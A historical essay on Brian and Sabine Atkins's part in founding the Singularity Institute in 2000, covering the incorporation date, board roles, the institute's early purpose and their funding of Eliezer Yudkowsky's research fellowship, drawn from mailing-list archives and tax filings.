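# Brian and Sabine Atkins and the founding of the Singularity Institute

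## The people and the plan before July 2000

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit whose founders wanted to create an artificial intelligence (AI) greater than human intelligence. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in Georgia in July 2000 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. The couple sat on its board and paid for its first research post, which Yudkowsky held. Their role is little known, mainly because Yudkowsky wrote the institute's main early publications and the couple left little behind except messages to email lists.

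### The Extropians list and SL4

All three founders belonged to the Extropians list, an email forum of the 1990s and early 2000s for people who hoped technology would radically improve human life. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described the Extropians as a group of futurists, centred in California, who wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Prominent members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, according to *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

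The Singularity, which in this circle meant the creation of intelligence greater than human, was a recurring subject on the list. Yudkowsky cared about little else. A second list, SL4, began in February 2000 for people who wanted to discuss superintelligent AI and its consequences without first having to defend the idea. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate with comfort. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's account, describes SL4 as Yudkowsky's offshoot of the Extropians list, with AI of general, human-like ability as its biggest topic. Subscribers later discussed the institute's affairs there.

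The archives of these lists are the best evidence for what happened before the institute existed, but the earliest messages are missing. In June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999, *Re: Nextropians*) was aghast to learn from an older subscriber that the Extropians list had once admitted only paying members and that nobody had archived its early days. The surviving messages begin in late 1996, early enough to include the Atkinses' arrival as a couple but perhaps not Brian's first appearance.

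### How the three met

Sabine Atkins introduced herself to the Extropians list on 14 September 2000 in a message titled *Introducing another Atkins*. She wrote that she had subscribed since the end of 1998 and had met her husband on the list. Until then she had mostly just read it, apart from a few posts under her maiden name, Sabine Stoeckel. She was a foreign-language correspondent by profession and was retraining in web development and system administration. She signed the message as a director of the Singularity Institute.

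She was prompted to write by the arrival of another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, a programmer who had just told the list that she was not related to Brian. Samantha Atkins also wrote on SL4, so "Atkins" alone in the archives can mean any of three people.

Brian's account matches his wife's. In *Re: Are you an extropian?* (2000), sent to the list on 8 June, he wrote that he was about to marry Sabine Stoeckel, "a fellow Extropian" he had met there in December 1998.

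The evidence is weaker for Brian and Yudkowsky. According to a November 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, titled *Yudkowsky*, the two men met on the same list after both had taken part in it for several years. The article has no named author and cites no source for the meeting. The account is still plausible, because Yudkowsky was posting to the list by November 1996 and Brian was on it by December 1998. Sabine does not appear in the article's account of the founding.

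Sabine's own first contact with Yudkowsky is harder to date. In her introduction, she told Samantha Atkins that she remembered Samantha attending "Eliezer's AI Plan to Singularity session", which suggests that Sabine was there too. She did not name the occasion. It may have been the spring 2000 gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms). On 18 May 2000, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), Yudkowsky announced a new paper on AI design and said that he would take it to Foresight if he could print it. It is only a guess that the session was held there, but if it was, two of the three founders had met face to face at least two months before the incorporation.

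### Where Brian Atkins's money came from

The 2005 Wikipedia text describes Brian Atkins only as an "internet entrepreneur". He gave more detail in a message of June 2000, during an argument with a subscriber who lived simply, earned little by choice and wanted to know what Atkins was doing for the cause. Atkins wrote that in 1997 and 1998 he had founded and sold Hypermart.net, a service that helped small businesses get started on the Web, and that he now spent most of his time researching investments. He said he had given $10,000 each to the Foresight Institute and to the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' own organisation, and was supporting Yudkowsky's research. He hoped to divert more and more money to such efforts as his investments grew.

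InternetNews reported on 4 August 1998, in *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998), that go2net, which ran a network of websites, had bought HyperMart. HyperMart provided free web hosting to a reported 60,000 businesses in about 175 countries and was adding some 400 a day. Neither side disclosed the price. InternetNews did not name HyperMart's founder, so Brian's connection to the company rests on his own word, though the dates agree and he was writing under his own name to people who knew him. How much he made from the sale is unknown.

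He also knew something about backing young organisations. Brian wrote that he had helped start a group of angel investors in Atlanta, people who put their own money into companies too new for professional funds. Ten months earlier, in *Re: extropian investment club* (Brian Atkins, 1999), he had said only that he had been "involved somewhat recently" with such a group. He thought the hard part was finding companies early enough, since by the time a start-up issued a real press release it had usually gone past the angel stage. He also thought investors had to meet the managers and question them closely before they could be confident enough to invest.

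### Yudkowsky's plan

Yudkowsky had wanted a backer with this sort of history since at least 1996. That November, somebody on the Extropians list suggested raising funds at *Star Trek* conventions, and Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Plan in Advance* that the idea was impractical and inadequate. He wrote that serious work towards the Singularity should draw on venture capital or, if it was too long-term or too dangerous for that, on "a single rich veteran of the short-term pushes", and that anything else was asking to become a cult. He wanted complete action plans ready for every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, an analysis of the legal problems that foundations and corporations face, and the names of Extropian executives, accountants and lawyers who could keep a company running. He would not organise any of this himself, because he said he was bad at long chains of sequential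 planning, and he told readers not to write to him to volunteer.

In April 1999 Yudkowsky tried to gather the people instead. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he announced a new email list to pool the "time, brains, influence, and money" of those who wanted to bring the Singularity about. (The list's charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", but he sent the announcement on 5 April for a launch on Sunday, 11 April.) He explained that the Extropians list had long drawn complaints about too little talk of what to do now, too many poor posts, and the absence of anyone with the resources to do anything. The new list therefore excluded philosophy and speculation, and he approved each member himself. Because Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, he would relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. He hoped poor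 enthusiasts would pick up some pragmatism from Internet tycoons and give them some vision in return.

That June he was working on a document called "The Path to Singularity", as he mentioned in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* (1999). It was probably the first version of the long text he published on 1 January 2000 and announced to the Extropians in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). The surviving copy of Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) includes revisions up to April 2001, including notes that the institute now exists and that much of the text is obsolete. However, the chapters on the institute were in the original, because the table of contents in the January announcement already lists them, including the parts on nonprofit status, funding and the board of directors.

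The plan's technical goal was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use the improvement to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky did not believe that any single team had the resources to write one. He proposed to release the core software as open source, like the Linux operating system, so that volunteers and then a whole industry would improve it. He set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise come first and might kill everyone.

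A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" was to support this effort by funding the prototype, supplying the legal and web infrastructure, and eventually paying for the seed AI project itself. By now Yudkowsky had turned against venture capital for the core work, because building a company would take too long. Investors would probably insist on keeping the software proprietary, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. They were also unlikely to accept that profit was a side effect. A nonprofit could apply for foundation grants and offer donors a tax deduction.

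### What the plan lacked

Yudkowsky thought the institute could start at a "skeleton" stage, with a board and nonprofit status but no income or spending, for between $1,000 and $12,000 in legal work. This would mainly make grant applications possible, but it would also give sympathisers something to send money to. For real work, his best guess was that the institute would need $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. That would support two full-time developers, one working on a new programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky himself working on the AI. He admitted that these figures were guesses, since he had found it very hard to learn what nonprofits cost to run. Without funding, he could count on about three part-time volunteers, and he warned that his own share of the work would soon become "very part-time".

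Yudkowsky expected the money to come from foundations and rich individuals, and he preferred the individuals. A foundation usually pays for a particular project that suits its own purposes, whereas a private donor can let an organisation spend the gift wherever it will do the most good. His primary strategy was therefore to find at least one donor so wealthy that the institute could stop worrying about funds. He assumed this person would turn up in Silicon Valley.

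Yudkowsky also lacked people to run the institute. Someone had to file tax returns, telephone foundations, talk to donors, give interviews, manage projects and write websites. He called this person the "founder" and said he was "extremely reluctant" to take the role because he thought he had the wrong personality for it. He asked readers who knew of a better candidate to get in touch. He also needed directors, most of whom had to take the Singularity seriously. He feared that a board of funders who had merely thought it sounded cool would lose its nerve or meddle with the design when the seed AI was almost ready to run. He also understood California law to require more non-employees than employees on a board. He expected the board to meet online because the most likely candidates lived all over the world.

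The Atkinses fit much of this description. Brian had made money on the Web, had run a business and already gave to related causes, and Sabine was learning to build and maintain websites. Both were among the few people who took the Singularity seriously. It is unclear whether *The Plan to Singularity* itself drew them in. Brian's message of 8 June 2000 shows only that he was already backing Yudkowsky's research less than two months before the three of them set up the institute.

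### What it takes to set up a nonprofit

In the United States two levels of government are involved. A state creates the corporation; the federal government decides whether it owes income tax.

The founders begin by filing articles of incorporation with a state office, giving the corporation's name, its purpose and an address where it can receive legal papers. Once the state accepts the articles, the corporation is a legal entity separate from its founders and can hold a bank account, sign contracts and employ people. The bylaws set its internal rules, such as how many directors there are, how they take office and how they vote. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors govern it as a board, often without pay, and are legally responsible for how it uses its money. The board appoints an executive director to run the organisation from day to day, although in a very small nonprofit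 a director may also do this job. Yudkowsky estimated the legal fees for the whole process at $10,000, or $15,000 at worst.

Incorporation does not by itself bring tax exemption. The corporation must apply to the Internal Revenue Service under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable, scientific, educational and religious organisations. If the application succeeds, the corporation pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. The IRS then classes the organisation as either a public charity or a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The classification depends largely on how widely an organisation's support is spread, so it matters to any charity that starts with one main donor. Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he had not found out exactly where the line ran, and supposed that it had to do with the ratio of assets to spending.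 In earlier drafts he had worried about having too few donors, but concluded that a handful of large funders would not be a problem.

An exempt organisation of any size must also file a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone may inspect. It reports income, spending, officers and purpose. These returns are valuable evidence because the early institute is so little documented. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, relies on them for the institute's stated mission.

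The institute received federal tax-exempt status the following spring. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001) that it had become a 501(c)(3) public charity and could accept tax-deductible donations by cheque or through PayPal.

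## The incorporation of July 2000

The founders most likely incorporated the Singularity Institute on Thursday, 27 July 2000. According to the institute's early "About" page, which *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes in a footnote, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins ("then Sabine Stoeckel") and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated it that day, and Georgia's Nonprofit Corporation Code governed it. The timeline's main entry has the same date and names, but it relies on the About page for them, so it isn't independent evidence.

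### The conflicting date

The November 2005 copy of Wikipedia's article *Yudkowsky* dates the founding five days earlier, to 22 July, without citing a source. It names only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders.

The About page is better evidence, though it was written after the founding. It mentions the institute's federal tax exemption, so at least that part dates from April 2001 or later. Still, the institute could check its own papers and had little reason to get the day wrong.

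The day of the week also makes the 27th more likely. A Georgia corporation normally comes into existence when the state files its articles of incorporation, and 22 July 2000 was a Saturday, when a state office was unlikely to be filing anything. The founders may have met that weekend to sign the papers or agree on the bylaws, and the state may have filed the articles the following Thursday, the 27th. That would explain both dates, but it is a guess, and the 22nd may be a mistake.

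Other early evidence supports the month but doesn't give the day. In its first tax return, a short version of Form 990 for small organisations, the institute explained that it had no financial history for 1996 to 1999 because it was incorporated in July 2000. In a note he later added to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky also dated the institute's creation to July 2000. On 2 August, in *Research Fellowship rules?*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked the Extropians list what forms he needed to file so that the institute could pay him.

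### Why Georgia

*The Plan to Singularity* had looked to California for the law governing the board and for a rich donor to fund the work. The founders chose Georgia instead, probably because Brian Atkins was there. He had helped start a group of angel investors in Atlanta, and Yudkowsky moved to the city shortly before the incorporation. When another subscriber wondered how big-city Atlanta would change him, Yudkowsky replied on 25 June 2000 that he had come from Chicago and saw little difference between the two cities, except that Atlanta was growing.

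The 2005 Wikipedia text also places the founding in Atlanta. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

### The founding documents

The articles of incorporation could settle most of what is uncertain. Georgia law requires them to name every incorporator and the corporation's first registered agent, and the state's filing stamp would give the date. They may also name the first directors, but the law does not require it. The bylaws would give the rules for the board but might not name its members. Both documents were evidently online in 2005, because the Wikipedia text directed readers to them, but neither appears to be online now.

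Georgia's corporate register should hold the filing date too, along with the registered agent's name and the yearly registrations listing the corporation's main officers. A search for Sabine Atkins would also need to cover the name Stoeckel. If the About page is right, she was still using that name on 27 July, and she had changed it by mid-September.

Two federal documents would help more with identifying the people involved than with dating the incorporation. One is the institute's application for tax exemption, which had to list the directors and describe the planned work. US charities must show this application to anyone who asks. The other is the first tax return, which has a section for officers, directors and their pay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* page lists a return for every year from 2000 to 2022. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence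 Research Institute Inc*, part of a public database of nonprofit tax filings, has financial figures only from 2010 onwards. The chronology takes the month of incorporation and the institute's purpose from the return for 2000, but neither shows who sat on the board.

The date of 27 July and the list of three founders both depend on the About page. The first return is consistent with that page, but it is equally consistent with a date of 22 July.

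### Who did what

"Founder" is not a legal role, unlike incorporator, first director and registered agent. An incorporator signs the articles and files them with the state, and may have no further role once the corporation exists. A first director sits on the board from the start. A registered agent receives legal papers for the corporation at an address in the state. One person can hold all three roles, and founders often have a lawyer act as incorporator or agent.

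The About page's wording suggests that all three founders were incorporators. It is not conclusive, because "incorporated by" can also mean that somebody had the idea and arranged for a lawyer to file the papers.

Both Atkinses were directors within weeks of the incorporation. Brian Atkins signed a message to the Extropians list as "Director" on 3 September 2000. Sabine Atkins called herself one of the institute's directors on 14 September and signed with the same title. These messages do not prove that the couple had been on the board since July, but the institute was at most seven weeks old when Sabine wrote, which left little time for an earlier board to have been replaced.

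Yudkowsky used a different title, "Research Fellow". His message of 2 August ends with only his name, email address and a link to the institute's website. He had adopted the title by 30 August, when he told the list in *Article to appear in FAZ tomorrow* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper, was about to publish an article of his on the Singularity. A fellow was neither an employee nor a contractor. Yudkowsky had looked into the legal differences and concluded that a fellowship best described what he would be doing until the institute had a project with several programmers. He may also have been a director, but he does not mention it in his messages from these weeks.

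None of the messages identify the registered agent. Brian is an obvious candidate because he seems to have been in Atlanta the longest, but a lawyer is just as likely.

| Role in 2000 | Brian Atkins | Sabine Atkins | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporator | Yes, according to the About page | Yes, according to the About page (as Stoeckel) | Yes, according to the About page |
| Director | Yes, by 3 September | Yes, by 14 September | Unknown |
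| Registered agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Research Fellow | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, by 30 August |

The 2005 Wikipedia text is therefore a poor reason to doubt that Sabine was a founder. The institute's own page includes her, and she was publicly calling herself a director within weeks. Two later pages also list all three founders: a 2011 copy of the Wikipedia article, *Singularity Institute*, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective charity. Both were written long afterwards, and the names could have come from the institute, so they add little evidence.

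Yudkowsky had supplied the plan, and Brian was already supporting his research in June. Sabine's part in the founding is less clear. She moved to the United States in July, so anything she did before then was probably done from abroad.

### No announcement on the Extropians list in August

The founders had met through the Extropians list, so it was a natural place to announce the institute and say who had created it. The list's subject index for August 2000, *Extropians*, covers 1,633 messages, and none of the subject lines announces a new institute. The closest is Yudkowsky's question about fellowship rules, in which he takes the institute's existence for granted and mentions neither of the Atkinses.

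The founders may still have announced the incorporation. They could have done so in the last few days of July, on SL4 or Yudkowsky's invitation-only list for Singularitarians, or in an August message about something else. Or they may have relied on the website, which Yudkowsky was already linking to on 2 August. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, first captured the site on 14 September.

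By early September, the list's subscribers could tell from signatures that Brian was a director and Yudkowsky a research fellow. Sabine introduced herself soon afterwards. None of these messages identifies the institute's founders.

### What the institute was for

Yudkowsky gave the clearest early statement of the institute's purpose in an argument on the Extropians list. On 3 September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent Extropian, asked whether the institute meant to study the approaching Singularity and find ways to deal with the rapid growth of machine intelligence, or was there to "exercise a belief system." "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that, according to the institute's analysis, this course was significantly more promising than any other, and that time was valuable.

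Brian Atkins replied a little over two hours later. He quoted Yudkowsky's answer without softening it and added only that John Smart, who ran a website called Singularity Watch, was working on the "other stuff", such as spreading ideas about the Singularity, studying it and eventually holding conferences. Brian evidently accepted that the institute existed to create the Singularity itself. Sabine's introduction eleven days later does not discuss the institute's aims, so her view at the time is unknown.

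On its tax return for 2000, the Singularity Institute gave its primary exempt purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it kept this purpose through 2006. In 2007 the institute changed its purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and added the aims of supporting outside research and creating a research community.

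"Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be reliably benevolent. Its presence on the return may not reflect the language the institute used in July 2000, because an organisation files its return after the year has ended, and the institute probably wrote these words in 2001. Yudkowsky was then finishing *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length treatment of the subject, and released a first version that April. The word does not appear in his reply to Vita-More or in Brian's.

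By that spring the institute was analysing both seed AI and Friendly AI and starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects, according to Yudkowsky's notice of the tax exemption, published by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001). Its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans.

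### Did they found it to accelerate AI?

Later summaries often say that the institute began in order to accelerate AI development and only afterwards started to worry about the risks. There is a good deal of truth in this. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted AI to grow as explosively as the Web had. He expected that the public or the government might object, and he wanted supporters to be ready to fight regulation of AI development, or to evade it if it passed. He was prepared to move the open-source project to Australia or even China if American laws became too inconvenient. The seed AI was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and his main worry was not that it might decide badly. The chronology dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to some time between 2000 and 2003.

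But the summary leaves out that he was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnological weapons. He counted any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System as failure, and widespread war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. So he was already trying to prevent a catastrophe in 2000, but he expected it to come from nanotechnology rather than AI. The 2005 Wikipedia text obscures this by tracing the founding to discussions of the "great risk and opportunity" of intelligence greater than human. That fairly describes the institute's concerns by 2005, but the messages from the summer of 2000 are much more about the opportunity than the risk.

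"Accelerating AI" also fits the January plan better than it fits the institute the three of them founded. The plan's open-source project and AI industry would have sped up the field in general, but the institute soon dropped that approach. On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the incorporation, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete because the institute now existed and his ideas about AI design had changed. In a note added by April 2001, he explained that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought, so an AI industry might be unnecessary. At that point the institute planned to have a private research team design its AI, rather than develop it as open source.

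## What the Atkinses did as directors

The Singularity Institute had at least three directors in its early years: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Brian often spoke for the institute on the Extropians list, so his public work is fairly easy to follow. There is much less evidence about the institute's administration, and none of it links a particular task to either of the Atkinses.

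### Seats on the board

By mid-September 2000 both Atkinses were signing their messages as "Director" and Yudkowsky as "Research Fellow". In November 2002, after the Atkinses could no longer pay for his post, Yudkowsky appealed for money in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) and confirmed there that he was also on the board. He had probably been a director since 2000, because the institute existed to carry out his plan.

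| Date | Brian Atkins | Sabine Atkins | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2000 | Signs as Director | Signs as Director | Signs as Research Fellow |
| April 2001 | Signs as Director | Signs with the institute's name but no title | Signs as Research Fellow |
| November 2002 | Says he will stay on the board | Will stay on the board, according to Brian | Calls himself both Research Fellow and Director |

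Sabine's signature has no title in *jm and his worries Re: Mainstreaming* (Sabine Atkins, 2001), a message of 28 April 2001. Brian wrote in November 2002 that they would both remain on the board, so the missing title is not evidence that she had resigned.

As directors, the Atkinses had authority over Yudkowsky's work. If the three of them were the only directors, the couple could outvote him. But no known message describes a board vote or a dispute between the couple and Yudkowsky about how to run the institute.

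The institute did have a rule for one conflict of interest, although the law did not require it. A paid director could steer an organisation's general funds towards himself, so Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that the institute would pay for his fellowship only from gifts that donors had expressly released for it.

The tax returns show a similar arrangement. Brandon Reinhart analysed the returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) while deciding whether to donate. He found that Yudkowsky received research grants from 2002 to 2005, and that the institute stated that, because he was also an officer, it had used no public funds for them. From 2006 it reported paying its key officers salaries instead. A board normally approves such a policy, so the Atkinses probably had a part in it.

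### Brian Atkins as a public voice

Brian used his title routinely. On 8 September 2000, he signed a two-sentence message as "Director", though it was about a quarrel on the list unrelated to the institute. The title alone therefore doesn't make a message an official statement. But he was clearly speaking for the institute when he wrote "we" or "SIAI", as he did several times that autumn in reply to critics.

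One of them was Eugene Leitl, a subscriber who had come to support temporarily holding back AI research. Leitl asked Brian and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would end up with the AI they were trying to build, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms. These methods generate many variants of a program and keep the ones that perform best, so the programmer does not design the result directly. On 2 October Brian replied that the institute had no plans "at this point" to use such methods and was the least of Leitl's worries. Leitl evidently thought Brian had a say in the technical work, and Brian did not correct him.

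Another subscriber, James Rogers, complained the same day that most plans for AI were grossly negligent about deployment. He wanted developers to prepare for things going wrong and to restrict an AI's resources until they were ready. Brian Atkins answered "for the record" that the institute did not plan to deploy its AI so carelessly. He relied on Yudkowsky's earlier messages to the list to explain what it would do instead.

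Brian also saw no "Turing Police" regulating AI and thought none was likely in the next 20 years. The name comes from the force that controls AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, disagreed. He thought that superhuman AI could easily take longer than 20 years and that progress would be gradual enough for the public to see it coming. He thought a worried society might then restrict the research.

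Brian Atkins replied that if AI was slow to arrive, Leitl had nothing to worry about, and that the list should discuss what to do if it wasn't. He thought a government was very unlikely to outlaw a kind of software that had become a huge market. He added that a government would have to allow useful programs while banning those that might lead to general intelligence, and asked whether officials would watch every line of code every hacker typed. These are good reasons to doubt that a ban would work, but the institute's case also depended on a small nonprofit building a safer AI than anyone else would, and his arguments don't support that claim.

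Brian pasted a long message from SL4 below his reply to Leitl that day. In it, Ben Goertzel, who was then developing an AI system called Webmind, wrote that he had no big concerns about AI becoming evil through its own motives. Another subscriber mistakenly quoted this as Brian's opinion, and Brian replied, "I did not write that."

Brian made his clearest statement about Friendly AI three weeks later, on 24 October. Yudkowsky had argued that gifts to the Extropy Institute could save lives very cheaply if they brought the Singularity even slightly closer. Samantha Atkins objected that the Singularity might destroy billions of lives instead. Brian answered that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity, "he means a friendly one." Brian called friendly AI an "all important" issue and thought the Extropy Institute helped with it too, because without such discussions more AI researchers would go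 off and do "clueless stuff".

Neither man had used the word "friendly" in his replies to Natasha Vita-More in early September. Brian was now using it to defend the institute, so its appearance on the first tax return was not just a product of 2001.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have checked these messages in advance. In the same discussion, Brian Atkins said that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was "definitely" thinking about the subject, since Minsky had attended a talk by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky, who had written Minsky off, replied in public that Minsky had not got very far and showed no sign of having learned anything from the talk.

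On 6 November a subscriber named Spike Jones asked what safety measures the institute had in mind and whether it would be able to switch its AI off. Brian Atkins replied that he thought about this every day, although he was "not even involved in the day to day work". He said the institute had no current plans for an off switch. It meant to reduce all possible risks before switching the AI on, and he believed it could because it would have "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations. This was overconfident, because programmers can know exactly how a program starts out and still fail to predict what it will become after rewriting itself.

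Brian admitted that the safety work was still only conceptual, but he expected the institute to produce a paper on it fairly soon. Yudkowsky released the first version of *Creating Friendly AI* the following April. Brian also warned that an unnamed competing project had some chance of "waking up" by 2003. He wished AI had an equivalent of the Foresight Institute to think through the dangers in advance. He apparently did not see the Singularity Institute in that role, presumably because its purpose was to build the AI.

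Brian's remark about day-to-day work is ambiguous. Jones had asked about the technology, so Brian probably meant that he took no part in the research. He could still have been handling the institute's paperwork.

### Tax exemption and office work

The main piece of paperwork was the application for tax exemption. Yudkowsky announced the institute's 501(c)(3) status on 8 April 2001 without mentioning who had prepared the application. An officer, a director or an authorised representative such as a lawyer has to sign the form. One of the Atkinses may well have handled it, since Brian had business experience and Yudkowsky had written in his plan that he himself was badly suited to running an organisation. It is just as possible that they paid a lawyer to do it.

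The exemption made gifts to the institute tax-deductible, probably including those from before the announcement. An exemption normally runs from the date of incorporation if a new organisation applies promptly, and the institute received its exemption within nine months.

In his notice for the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky called the Singularity Institute a public charity, although it depended heavily on the Atkinses. It did not need to have many donors already, because at that time the IRS usually classified new charities provisionally, according to the support they expected over their first five years.

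Yudkowsky appears to have created the institute's early website. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him as the author of its home page and news page. Sabine Atkins had trained in web development and may have helped build or maintain the site, but she did not mention working on it when she introduced herself to the Extropians.

Yudkowsky also ran the email lists. The institute's site hosted his list for Singularitarians, with a notice that it should be regarded as under his personal control. He announced SL4's monthly online chat in *SL4 CHAT* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Sabine set up her own list, PosthumanLounge, which she announced in *New mailinglist* (Sabine Atkins, 2001). It helped people interested in futurist ideas arrange meetings and dates. She ran it on her own domain, so it shows that she could administer a list, but not that she did so for the institute.

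Somebody also had to keep the accounts and file the yearly returns. The sources for these years do not identify that person.

### The first managers

The institute began giving specific jobs to other people before the Atkinses stopped funding it. According to the chronology, Dmitriy Myshkin took charge of developing Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's plan, in July 2001. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002. In October the institute expanded its website and started an email list for volunteers.

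The Singularity Institute still had nobody to run it as a whole. On 30 April 2003, nearly three years after the founding, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director, a job close to that of "founder", which he had not wanted for himself in 2000. If Brian or Sabine had been doing the job informally, that was evidently no longer enough.

The institute announced Tyler Emerson as executive director on 4 March 2004. Two months later, in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, Emerson (2004) described his job as "guiding the Institute", with a focus on management, marketing, fundraising and planning. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, had become advocacy director in April. He was to represent the institute at conferences and explain its mission to a wider audience, a more formal version of what Brian had been doing on the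 Extropians list. The bulletin doesn't say whether either man was paid.

Emerson's bulletin reads like the work of a more organised institute. Volunteers met online every Sunday. The institute was preparing a website on the weaknesses of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*, and was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards Yudkowsky's salary.

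The institute had also become stricter about safety. Brian had written in 2000 that it would make progress on safety as it went along. In 2004, its policy was not to begin any project that might endanger humanity's survival until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone.

A board normally chooses the executive director and adopts such a policy, so the Atkinses probably voted on both if they were still directors. Emerson thanked donors and volunteers by name and mentioned neither of them, but he did not list the directors and referred readers to the institute's "About" page for the board.

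On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had assumed in his plan that a rich donor would turn up in Silicon Valley. In December 2005 the investor Peter Thiel began matching gifts to the institute. The Atkinses could keep their board seats after the move because the board could meet online.

### When the Atkinses left the board

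The Atkinses left the board some time between November 2002 and 2014. ProPublica's summaries of the institute's tax returns list officers by name only from 2014 onwards. The 2014 list includes unpaid directors as well as paid staff, but neither Brian nor Sabine is on it.

The earlier returns, listed on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, should narrow this down to a year for each of them. They should also give each director's average weekly hours and show whether Brian or Sabine was treasurer or secretary, which would be the best evidence of who did the administrative work. The couple were probably unpaid, since Yudkowsky is the only officer whose pay Reinhart describes for 2002 to 2005.

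## How the Atkinses paid for the first research post

For more than two years, the Atkinses paid Yudkowsky to work full time for the Singularity Institute and let him live rent-free on property they owned. The main evidence is an email of 7 November 2002, in which Yudkowsky quoted Brian's announcement that the support was ending and asked for someone else to provide it.

### The end of the support

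Brian wrote that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially because of "a long series of personal financial issues". He stressed that they were stopping "solely due to our finances" and still thought the institute well worth helping. They would stay on the board. He did not expect the change to affect the institute's plans or the donations in its main fund. Only the Research Fellowship, Yudkowsky's post, would need new funding.

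Yudkowsky said the fellowship had been worth $24,000 a year, and he guessed he would need about $32,000 to be equally well off without the free housing. He could survive on $24,000, but would probably have to give up conferences. He had some savings, and an earlier major donor, whom he did not name, had given enough to continue the fellowship for four months from November. Without new support, he would live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him enough energy for some work on the Singularity. He said he would consider that a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part time.

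### How much the couple gave

The $8,000 gap between Yudkowsky's two figures is a rough estimate of the housing's yearly value, based on what he expected to pay to live elsewhere. Providing the space may have cost the Atkinses much less.

At these rates, the couple would have given him about $54,000 in cash and $18,000 in housing over 27 months, or $72,000 altogether. This assumes that they supported him from August 2000, just after the incorporation, through October 2002, the month before the stopgap gift replaced their support.

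| Period | Months | Cash, at $24,000 a year | Housing, at $8,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–December 2000 | 5 | $10,000 | $3,300 |
| 2001 | 12 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| January–October 2002 | 10 | $20,000 | $6,700 |
| Total | 27 | $54,000 | $18,000 |

The start date is an assumption. Yudkowsky asked on 2 August 2000 how the institute could pay him, so the payments were probably about to begin. But Brian was already supporting his research in June, and Yudkowsky was living in Atlanta by the end of that month, so the housing may have started earlier. Each extra month would add about $2,700 to the total.

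The constant rate is also an assumption, since Yudkowsky gave only one figure for the fellowship and it may have started lower. He did not say outright that the Atkinses paid all of it, but Brian's statement that the fellowship now needed other funding suggests that they paid all or nearly all.

The estimate also leaves out any other gifts, such as Brian's support before the incorporation. The couple may also have paid the institute's legal fees and running costs. Yudkowsky had expected the legal work to cost between $10,000 and $15,000. If the Atkinses paid for it, their total would be closer to $85,000.

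The institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2002, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists on its website, are the best source for correcting the cash figure. If the assumptions are right, the returns should show grants of roughly $10,000 for 2000 and $24,000 each for 2001 and 2002. About $4,000 of the 2002 amount would have come from the stopgap donor, for November and December.

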